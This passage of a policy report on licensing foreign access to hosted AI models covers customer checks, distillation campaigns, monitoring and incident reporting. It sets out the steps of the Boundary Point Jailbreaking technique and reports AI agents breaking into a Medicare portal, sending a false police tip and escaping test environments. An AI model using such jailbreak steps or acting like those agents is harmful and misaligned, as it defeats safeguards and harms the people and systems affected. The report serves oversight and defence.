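A user's location is the easiest detail to check, because the provider sees an internet address with every direct request. But anyone can buy a VPN, a service that relays traffic through another country. Location is therefore more useful for choosing which accounts to examine than for deciding who gets access.

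Passport checks are burdensome on a large scale. If 100 million users each spent three minutes on one, they would lose five million hours, and the provider would hold 100 million identity documents, which would be a target for thieves. A passport also identifies only the person who opened the account, and someone else may be using it a month later. Since the draft license defines a foreign user by verified country of residence or incorporation, the provider rarely needs to know nationality. Identity documents are more useful for making bans last, because a banned user would have to find another person's papers instead of just a new email address.

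Ownership is public record in some countries and nearly impossible to establish in others. BIS has warned of "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data" in certain jurisdictions, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

No document proves a customer's intent. Reddie worries that rules about use force private companies to judge that intent, although the companies' commercial interests may not match the public's. A license can reduce this problem by requiring proof of permission instead of proof of intent. For example, a provider can't tell whether a penetration tester is honest, but it can call the company named in the tester's contract and ask whether that company ordered the test.

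### One request through four companies

All these checks become harder when the user is not the provider's direct customer. Suppose a clerk at a shipping firm in Jakarta types a question into a logistics application. The application's developer is in Singapore and buys model access from a reseller that offers many companies' models through one connection. The reseller buys that access from an American cloud platform, which passes the request to the model.

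| Party | What it knows | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The clerk's login, internet address and question | Whether similar questions are arriving through other applications |
| Reseller | The developer's account, payments and volume of requests | Who the clerk is |
| Cloud platform | The reseller's company documents and bills | Who the developer and the clerk are |
| Model provider | The question, the answer and an account number | Who the developer and the clerk are |

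The model provider has the best tools for judging whether a question is dangerous but knows almost nothing about the person who asked it. The developer of the application could find out who the user is but probably has no classifier for cyberattacks. On some cloud platforms, the cloud company runs the model and keeps the records, so the provider may not see the question. A license that covers such a platform has to bind the cloud company too.

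The clerk doesn't need a VPN to hide their location from the provider. The application's server contacts the reseller, so any IP address passed on to the provider belongs to a machine in Singapore wherever the clerk is, even in Pyongyang.

Identity checks on customers don't stop someone who uses a verified customer's stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, suspected to be affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, who stole API keys from several companies. Programs use these keys as passwords to reach an AI service. The criminals used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A know-your-customer check on the key's owner would have turned up nothing wrong.

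Shell companies can defeat checks on ownership. Anthropic reports that the Chinese AI company MiniMax set up a reselling service through a company with no obvious links to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax wanted to collect users' conversations with those models for training.

Checking who the user is does almost no good if the user can forward the answers. As the R Street Institute points out, nothing in the June order stopped an American from querying Fable 5 and sending the answers to a foreigner. Data vendors also sell answers in bulk. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from such vendors. The conversations came from people who had used Claude through applications or routing services that kept copies, and all of those people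 could have been honest users in permitted countries.

Some users do not know which model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI was forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data on a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek similarly relayed requests from an IT operator working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defense ministry. These people reached an American model without trying to, and they are close to the kind of user that Lutnick's order was meant to exclude.

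### What the distillation campaigns showed

The best evidence on how well user checks work comes from distillation, because copying a model's abilities takes so many of its answers that the traffic is hard to hide completely. In February 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo about distillation. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reaching its models through "obfuscated third-party routers". DeepSeek's staff had also written code to collect the answers automatically, according to Just Security. OpenAI described the methods as increasingly sophisticated, according to the Taipei Times (2026), citing Bloomberg.

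Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges. The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in September were far larger.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
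| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | No count given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |

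Anthropic had already made a smaller accusation against Alibaba in June. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told US senators and White House officials that it had counted nearly 25,000 accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. That period overlaps with the one in the later accusation, so the totals can't be added. Traffic may have grown quickly over the summer, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba after it sent the letter, in which case its first count missed most of the campaign.

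Limits on individual accounts would have caught some of this traffic. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account, more than four times as many as the busy programmer in the earlier example. But Moonshot's relay sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which is about what a casual user might send.

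The provider therefore has to look for connections between accounts. Anthropic noticed that groups of accounts shared payment methods, sent nearly identical prompts and were active at coordinated times. In some cases, technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of laboratory staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so it could see MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch.

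Banning accounts had limited effect. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. A single network of resold accounts had more than 20,000 running at once, and it mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests to make detection harder. Anthropic now tries to trace each network to an organization and ban all of its accounts together. It can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. Other measures make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. For example, Claude summarizes its internal reasoning before responding.

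Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls, so its claims need some outside support. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name five of the seven laboratories in Anthropic's report, add a sixth company, StepFun, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China's commerce ministry says such accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The advisory makes it hard to dismiss the campaigns as Anthropic's invention, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data. The exact counts come from Anthropic's logs, and a regulator would want to see how Anthropic linked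 the accounts to each laboratory.

Anthropic already barred all these laboratories from using Claude, so the campaigns show how a ban on users in one country can fail. The legal penalties of a government ban would probably make American cloud companies and resellers more careful, but they would do much less to deter a laboratory in Beijing. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, although Fable 5 had been online for only about a month in total when Moonshot released K3's weights.

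In at least one case, safeguards protected an ability that the restriction on Chinese users had failed to protect. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's hacking abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the model's cyber classifiers spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. A license that applied to only one American provider would have the same weakness, because Zhipu could turn to another provider's model.

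### Screening a million accounts

Even a good check produces many false alarms when hostile users are rare. Suppose a provider has one million accounts, of which 1,000 are hostile. A check that catches 90% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 900 hostile accounts and 9,990 non-hostile ones.

| | Hostile | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
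| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged accounts are hostile (900 ÷ 10,890). If the provider banned them all, it would turn away 11 legitimate customers for every hostile one, and 100 hostile accounts would remain.

It would be better to treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. If an employee spends half an hour on each flagged account, the reviews take about 5,400 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. Alternatively, the provider could run a second check with the same error rates on the flagged accounts and ban only those that fail both. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the provider would ban 810 hostile accounts and about 100 legitimate ones, so 89% of the banned accounts would be hostile. However, 190 hostile accounts would escape instead of 100. While the provider investigates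 a flagged account, it can tighten the safeguards on it without closing it, which harms an honest customer much less than a ban.

The agencies' advisory recommends a less visible measure, subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. This might work well against an account the provider is almost sure about. But if the provider did this to every flagged account in the example, 9,990 legitimate customers would get worse answers without knowing why. The advisory also says that the Chinese companies test answer quality to detect such countermeasures, so they might notice the change before legitimate customers do.

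How much the missed accounts matter depends on what their owners want. Someone who wants to break into one company needs only one account. But the 100 accounts that escape the first check would need almost five years to collect 151 million exchanges, because they could send only about 85,000 a day at the peak rate of Alibaba's accounts.

Even for distillation, catching most accounts may not be enough to stop a large network. If a check catches 90% of a network of 20,000 accounts, the remaining 2,000 could send 1.7 million exchanges a day at the same rate, slightly more than Alibaba's average. Tests for a license should therefore measure how many hostile operators a provider stops, not only how many accounts. Testers could build a small network of linked accounts and see whether discovering one leads the provider to the rest.

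### Three tiers of access

No provider can investigate a million customers thoroughly, so it makes sense to investigate each one in proportion to what they can do with the model.

| Tier | Checks | Safeguards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open account | Location, payment and links to other accounts | Strict classifiers | False accounts in large numbers |
| Verified organization | Registration, ownership and a named person responsible for logins | Standard classifiers, with more security work allowed | Stolen logins and hidden owners |
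| Vetted partner | The same, plus a specific purpose and controls on staff | Some safeguards off | One bad admission or one dishonest employee |

As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the open tier depends on the classifiers and the vetted tier depends on the choice of customers. Most companies would fit in the middle tier. A bank's programmers could test their own systems without the interruptions that an anonymous user would face, and the bank would be responsible for how they used the model.

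Project Glasswing, an example of the vetted tier, is small enough for people to examine each applicant. Spending 40 hours on each of 150 organizations would take 6,000 hours, not much more than the total for the half-hour reviews of flagged accounts in the screening example. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations can use. This is encouraging, though Anthropic may have missed some. It also doesn't show that a vetted partner would never misuse the models for hacking, which takes much less traffic than distillation.

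OpenAI's Daybreak program, by contrast, lets users apply for access to GPT-6 Cyber. An open application process admits useful defenders whom nobody would have thought to invite, such as volunteers who maintain obscure software. It also attracts attackers, who want the same access. Anthropic has had this problem too. It said in February that people setting up fraudulent accounts most commonly exploited its programs for education, security research and startups, and it tightened verification for all three.

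Suppose 10,000 people apply to such a program and 200 of them are hostile. The check from the earlier example catches 180 and wrongly flags 98 legitimate applicants, so about 65% of flagged applicants are hostile, compared with 8% among ordinary accounts. The check is no more accurate than before, but a larger share of the people it screens are hostile. It still admits 20 attackers to a model with fewer safeguards, which may well be worse than missing 100 on the open tier.

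Providers should therefore limit access even for vetted partners. A provider could let a penetration-testing firm use the hacking tools only on one client's systems, during its three-month contract, and from devices it has registered. A fraudulent applicant would then gain less, and a stolen login would be harder to use. Small firms will find these limits tedious, and some will probably prefer an open model they can use without vetting.

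### Passing duties down the chain

A regulator can license the provider but can't easily license every application developer in Singapore, so it can require the provider to sell only to intermediaries that accept duties by contract and impose them on their own customers. Each company would verify its direct customers, ban resale on weaker terms, forbid the sale of stored conversations and help trace suspicious requests.

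Tracing doesn't require everyone in the chain to know the user's name:

1. The application gives each user a random code and keeps the list that links codes to names.
2. It sends the code with every request, and the reseller and the cloud platform pass the code on unchanged.
3. If the provider sees dangerous requests from one code, it blocks that code at once, without shutting down the whole application.
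4. In a serious case, an authority with a legal order asks the application for the name behind the code.

The clerk in Jakarta would lose little privacy under this system, because the provider would see only a number. But many services would have to change how they work. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, some resellers that combine many companies' models automatically obscure information about their users. A license could require the provider to refuse requests from such services, or to treat all their traffic as coming from one unknown user and apply the strictest safeguards.

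A dishonest application could assign many codes to one user or the same code to many users. Auditors could find the crudest cheating by opening accounts with the application and checking which codes reach the provider. They could also compare traffic across companies. The agencies' advisory recommends that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers combine what they see, because the Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests among several of them and switch automatically to another when one blocks them.

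Each additional intermediary makes the provider's information less reliable. If the application, the reseller and the platform each pass on accurate information 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the provider gets an accurate record for only 73% of requests (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A license could therefore allow several intermediaries for a model with strict safeguards but require direct sales to vetted partners for a model with weaker safeguards.

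Contracts work only if breaking them is expensive. Suppose a reseller earns $50,000 from a customer it should refuse, and an audit has a 20% chance of catching it. If the penalty is below $250,000, the reseller still profits on average from making the sale. A small reseller may not have $250,000, so the provider could require a deposit or insurance before selling to it. This would deter careless resellers, but not a shell company whose owner wants the model's answers more than the deposit.

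Intermediaries also need to know what they are liable for. If they were liable for every hostile customer, however careful they had been, many would refuse foreigners, and the license would become a ban run by private companies. If they were liable only for what they knew, they would have a reason not to investigate their customers. Export law partly deals with this by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. A license could list the required checks and protect from liability any intermediary that carried them out honestly and reported its suspicions.

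### Headquarters and ultimate parents

In November 2026, BIS published a rule on advanced AI chips that shows how a regulator can define a foreign customer without asking anyone's nationality. Chinese companies that could not import these chips could still rent time on them in other countries, and BIS (2026) said the rule would prevent them from getting around existing restrictions this way.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, a seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is headquartered in one of those places. If a data center in Norway rents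 chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, the subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese, while a California company with a Chinese founder would not.

A "significant amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, has about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Data centers that work together count as one. The rule also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after buying the chips. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

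The legal mechanism would not transfer easily to hosted models. BIS controls the sale and movement of the chips and makes the license depend on who will use them, but a model on a server in Virginia may involve no exported item for BIS to attach such a condition to. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the new rule narrows BIS's earlier position on remote use of hosted software but does not entirely overturn it. Congress would probably still have to grant the authority, but it could borrow the definition.

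For companies, the definition has clear advantages over nationality. The provider can check a company once and serve all its employees, whatever their passports, as long as it checks again when the owner changes. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a listed company, and similar wording in a model license could cover a shell company that buys answers for a laboratory in Shanghai. Counting linked facilities together is also worth copying. A model license could add up all the accounts that serve one ultimate parent, so that a customer could not avoid a limit by splitting its requests.

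The definition would also exclude many people who pose no special danger. Volvo Cars is based in Gothenburg, but its majority owner is the Chinese company Geely, so a Swedish engineer at Volvo would count as a Chinese user. The definition makes some sense against distillation, because a parent company might order its subsidiary to collect the model's answers, but much less as a way to find criminals, who could work for any company or for none.

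Private individuals have no headquarters or parent company, and they hold a large share of a model provider's accounts. The draft license's test of verified residence could cover them, but a laboratory can pay individuals to open accounts. The chip rule partly avoids this problem because few individuals rent 750 advanced chips. A model license could have a similar threshold for distillation, perhaps a million exchanges a month. Alibaba's campaign would have exceeded that threshold within a day, if someone had linked the accounts. No such threshold would be safe for hacking, since a single answer might be enough.

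Companies can also change their structure to pass the test. A firm founded in Beijing could move its headquarters to Singapore and leave most of its engineers where they were. Or several Chinese investors could jointly own a company without any of them being its parent. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, a September 2025 rule that the agency suspended for a year that November, addressed the second problem. The rule added up the shares of all owners on the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions. If one listed company owned 30% of a firm and another owned 25%, the firm faced the same restrictions as they did. A combined stake of 49% did not trigger the restrictions, but BIS told exporters to treat a significant minority stake or shared board members as a warning sign.

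None of these tests reveals an owner determined to stay hidden. The chip rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers' direct and indirect ownership (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A data center with 50 large customers can do that. A model provider could do it for its vetted partners and largest corporate customers, but it could hardly research the ownership of every small business that pays $20 a month. MiniMax's reselling service would have counted as Chinese under the headquarters test, but only after someone discovered that it belonged to MiniMax.

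## Checking compliance and responding to failures after approval

Tests and customer checks describe a hosted system at the time of the examination, but a license runs for months or years. In that time the provider will change the system, attackers will change their methods, and some safeguards will fail. The regulator has to detect these changes and failures and respond without shutting down the model over every flaw.

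### Why a pass expires

A test result applies to one combination of model, classifier and threshold, and providers often change all three. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a certificate from July would have covered an outdated model by September. Classifiers can change between releases. When Anthropic published the categories of request that Fable 5 should block, it warned that the classifiers might change in response to feedback. A threshold is even easier to change, since an engineer only has to edit a number, and a provider has a reason to raise it if customers complain about false positives.

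A pass can also lose its value while the provider changes nothing, because attackers find new methods. An example is UK AISI's automated technique from February 2026, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Attackers usually learn little from a blocked request, because a near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt. CNAS describes how the technique gets around this:

1. The attacker takes a large batch of harmful requests that the system blocks and adds random distortions to the text until some of them get through.
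2. The share that gets through serves as a score. The attacker tries different wordings of an attack text, which goes in front of every request, and keeps those that raise the score.
3. The attacker reduces the distortion a little and repeats the search, so the attack text has to do more of the work.
4. Once the distortion is gone, the requests read normally and the attack text still gets them through. It often works on requests outside the original batch too.

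A regulator should therefore retest when somebody publishes a new method, even if the three months in the draft license have not passed. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet model providers every month to judge whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The regulator could use those meetings to decide when an early retest is necessary.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that an ability that is advanced today may later be common defensive practice. If that happens, a retest can also justify looser safeguards.

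Between official tests, a regulator can monitor public ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests new releases with private questions. In November it estimated that a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of defeating the chemical-weapons safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also counts whether models answer harmless requests, and so penalizes providers that just block more. The index relies partly on public tests, which providers can train for, and on common attack techniques. A sudden decline in measured safety on either site would be a good reason to investigate, but a steady score is little evidence of how well the safeguards would withstand an expert attacker.

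### Is the tested version the one in use?

A regulator can collect several kinds of evidence about the running system, and each has a different gap.

| Evidence | What it proves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Version records | Which version the provider says it was running at a given time | The provider may leave out a change |
| Notice of changes | That the regulator had a chance to retest | The provider decides what counts as a change |
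| Signed configuration records | That a particular machine loaded particular software and settings | Other machines may run something else |
| Unannounced test accounts | How the system treated those requests on that day | The provider may recognize the testers |
| Sampled logs | How the safeguards treated real customers | Entries may be missing |

A signed configuration record contains a single digital fingerprint covering the model, the classifiers, their thresholds and the rules for routing requests. The machine's chip signs the record, as in the foreign data center described earlier. Each record should include the fingerprint of the previous one, and the provider should send the latest fingerprint to the regulator every day. If someone at the company changes an old record, every later fingerprint will stop matching the regulator's copies.

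Even correcting a typo changes the fingerprint, so the license needs a rule for trivial changes and for urgent ones. A sensible rule would let the provider tighten a safeguard immediately and report it within a day, but require a retest before it loosens one. People will disagree about whether a change tightens or loosens a safeguard, because a new classifier may block more requests overall and still miss some that the old one caught.

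Providers also rarely run a single version. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers risky, and a provider may test a new classifier on a small share of its customers. The version records should list every configuration with its share of traffic. If an undeclared configuration handles 5% of requests at random, 59 test requests give a 95% chance that at least one reaches it (1 − 0.95⁵⁹), though the testers will notice it only if it behaves differently from the declared ones.

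Unannounced test accounts should be hard to distinguish from ordinary customers' accounts. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. A provider could do something similar, even by accident, if its staff learned which accounts belonged to inspectors and treated their complaints with special care. Inspectors should open accounts in several countries, buy some access through resellers, and mix their attacks with ordinary work.

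Such accounts can detect a gradual decline with little testing if inspectors use a fixed set of attacks. If the approved version blocks 99% of the set and inspectors send 200 of these attacks every month, about two should get through. If the block rate has slipped to 95%, about ten should. An inspector who raises the alarm at six or more would catch that decline in about 94% of months, and would raise a false alarm in fewer than 2% of months when the rate is still 99%. This method detects declines only against attacks that the regulator already knows.

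Inspectors can replay real traffic from randomly chosen moments in the logs. They run the logged requests and answers through the approved classifier and compare its decisions with those in the log. If the approved classifier blocks an exchange that the log shows as allowed, a different classifier was probably running. To check that the log is complete, inspectors look for their own test requests. If they sent 300 and find all 300, the formula from the jailbreak tests gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of requests missing from the log, as long as the company couldn't tell which requests came from inspectors.

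### Misuse spread over many requests

Monitoring is most valuable when no single request looks dangerous. Suppose, as in the earlier screening example, that one account in a thousand is hostile, and that an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an ordinary programmer to ask a certain kind of question about login systems. One such question doesn't justify any action, but twenty from the same account multiply the odds that it is hostile by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, if each is independent evidence.

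| What the provider can see | Chance that the user is hostile |
|---|---|
| One question | 0.15% |
| Two questions from one of ten unlinked accounts | 0.2% |
| Ten questions, because the log has lost the other ten | 5% |
| All twenty questions, from one account or from accounts the provider has linked | 77% |

The second row describes an attacker who spreads the questions over ten accounts, and the third describes one who spreads them over 60 days when the provider keeps logs for 30. The questions aren't independent, because an honest programmer repairing a login system may ask all twenty in an afternoon. The 77% is therefore too high, and a person should look at the account before anyone closes it. But the difference between the rows still shows why monitoring depends on linking accounts and keeping records.

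The same method should work against Boundary Point Jailbreaking. It needs many attempts, most of them blocked, and an account that sends thousands of nearly identical forbidden requests is easy to notice. But an attacker can also split the requests across accounts.

To do this, the provider needs the requests and answers, their times, the safeguards' scores, the version in use, payment and device details, and any user codes that intermediaries pass on. It needs the text of the requests and answers to find out who used a new jailbreak before it was reported, and inspectors need the text for their replays. Keeping only the scores would protect privacy and be enough for the sums in the table, but not for these two tasks.

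Privacy law limits how long providers can keep user data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, so a provider with European customers must justify how long it keeps the data. Many business customers want no retention at all. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under "zero data retention", the usual arrangement for such customers, the provider analyzes requests and answers and then discards them. Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ruled this out. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that companies objected because the requirement made the models difficult to use with sensitive information.

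Anthropic changed its data retention policy on September 1 after customers objected, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Under the new system, business customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. The Stack reports that Anthropic's software must still be able to scan the data for misuse, but the customer sets the retention policy. When the software flags something, the alert goes to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads it. In August, OpenAI had announced a system that monitors requests without retaining them.

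Letting customers hold the logs and receive the alerts works well for a bank whose employee misuses the model or whose password is stolen, because the bank will want to know. But a front company would receive the alerts about its own attack and learn which requests to avoid. An attacker who uses stolen logins at ten companies would also be harder to find, because each company would hold only part of the evidence. A license could allow customer-held logs only for organizations that the provider has vetted. It could also set a retention period that the customer can't shorten, and require that the provider be told the number and severity of each customer's alerts, without the logged text.

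### Failures that companies report themselves

The draft license requires the provider to report a serious jailbreak within 24 hours. Two incidents in 2026 give reason to doubt that companies will discover or report their failures nearly that fast. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

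In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police complained about how long it took to detect and report the tip, which was two months. The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam.

Both incidents involved the companies' own agents rather than foreign customers, so they don't show how quickly either company would report a customer's attack. They should also have been easier to catch than most foreign attacks, because a company knows who is running its own agents, with no false identities to see through, and can read their records without intruding on a customer's privacy.

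The Philadelphia case also exposes a weakness in the 24-hour rule. If the clock starts when the provider discovers a failure, a provider that takes two months to notice and then reports within a day has complied, and providers have an incentive not to look. The license should therefore include a separate test of detection that stages incidents and times the provider's response. The license should also require the provider to warn anyone its model has harmed, as well as the regulator, since Australia needed to know about the portal more urgently than any office in Washington did.

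Outside researchers find many failures before the provider does, but often can't report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a specific channel for reporting jailbreaks. The two companies' bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require confidentiality agreements that can prevent participants from telling a government or another company whose model has the same flaw. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to the problem, since a written record of a known flaw could later help a plaintiff.

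After the June block, Anthropic opened a much better channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, publish once the timing is agreed, and tell other affected companies, although Anthropic pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure rather than the size of the risk, which suggests that a license condition would work.

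They would eventually hand the job to an independent clearinghouse, like the center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Longpre and Appel (2025) had made a similar proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, with a standard report form and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. In July 2026 a group of universities released a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports about AI models to the Carnegie Mellon center, but it depends on developers choosing to respond.

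A second channel would also let the regulator estimate how many failures nobody has reported. Suppose the provider reports 40 jailbreaks in a year, researchers send 20 to the clearinghouse, and 10 appear on both lists. The provider found half of the researchers' jailbreaks, so it probably found about half of all jailbreaks, and the total is around 80 (40 × 20 ÷ 10). Fifty are on at least one list, which leaves about 30 that nobody has reported. The true number is probably higher, because jailbreaks that are easy to find tend to appear on both lists and hard ones on neither. If the provider's list contains almost none of the researchers' jailbreaks, the provider is either monitoring poorly or withholding jailbreaks it found.

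### Who can demand to look inside

None of this works unless inspectors have the right to see the records. Three existing arrangements give governments different amounts of power, and none was designed to control foreign access.

| | US voluntary arrangement | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it, if the developer agrees | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models | Developers publish their own safety frameworks, and the state can check their claims |
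| Incident reports | Whatever the company has promised | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Penalty | None for declining | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on market access | Up to $1 million per violation |

The American arrangement covers the period before release, when a government can learn the most about a model's abilities but little about how its safeguards perform in use. It gives officials no right to inspect the system after release. They can still apply strong informal pressure because Commerce can reimpose export controls, but threatening to shut down the service is a clumsy way to obtain logs.

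The European powers come closest to what a license needs. They took effect on August 2, 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, which is large enough to justify funding a good compliance department. The scope of the powers is not yet clear. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers such tests. That exemption would matter less for a model already on sale to customers.

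SB 53, which California passed in 2025, relies more on the companies. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. This flexible approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But when a company writes its own framework, an inspector can mainly check whether the company followed it. Ziosi and colleagues also think that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and should ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Most jailbreaks would not count as critical safety incidents under the law, which mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

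*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would go further and station independent examiners inside the companies. It compares their role to that of Pentagon staff in weapons factories and to federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. A resident examiner would learn of a threshold change in the morning meeting rather than from a quarterly report. Examiners who spend years in one company can start to adopt its views, so the regulator should rotate them.

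Importing countries have fewer options. The US government has reportedly asked to test new models before UK AISI does, and UK AISI did not get to test Anthropic's September model before its release. The order of testing matters mainly because time is short. UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If American agencies use their full 30 days and the company releases the model the next day, British testers get no access before the public does.

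The US government understandably wants to be the first to learn what a new model can do to American systems. But an Indonesian or Australian minister can't base a decision on classified benchmarks or on a conclusion passed along by the provider. Importing countries may also have questions that American testers never ask, such as whether the classifiers work as well in Indonesian as in English. Ziosi and colleagues point out that before allowing a model, many governments will want assurance that it was tested, and afterward they will want reports when it causes serious harm within their borders.

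A license could reserve perhaps a week before launch for testers from partner countries and require that they receive the full results and incident reports that concern them. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, so such cooperation is possible. A country without these arrangements can still test the public product through ordinary accounts. That would reveal weak safeguards in its own language, but not the kind of reliance on a single layer of protection that SecureBio found.

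### Scoring a jailbreak

Responding to a report requires judging how serious it is. CNAS proposed four criteria for this on June 26, and Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale a few days later, when Fable 5 returned. The scale runs from 0 (merely informative) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the last. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples of the extremes. A public prompt that turns off the safeguards for many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while help with a common attack on website databases that any tutorial explains is CJS-0.

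To reach a level, Anthropic adds up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. This fits the earlier formula for misuse, which multiplies its terms, if each extra point stands for several times more danger. Adding points then amounts to multiplying dangers, just as adding logarithms multiplies numbers. This also explains why a capability gain of zero needs a special rule. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so Anthropic stops there and assigns CJS-0 whatever the other scores would be.

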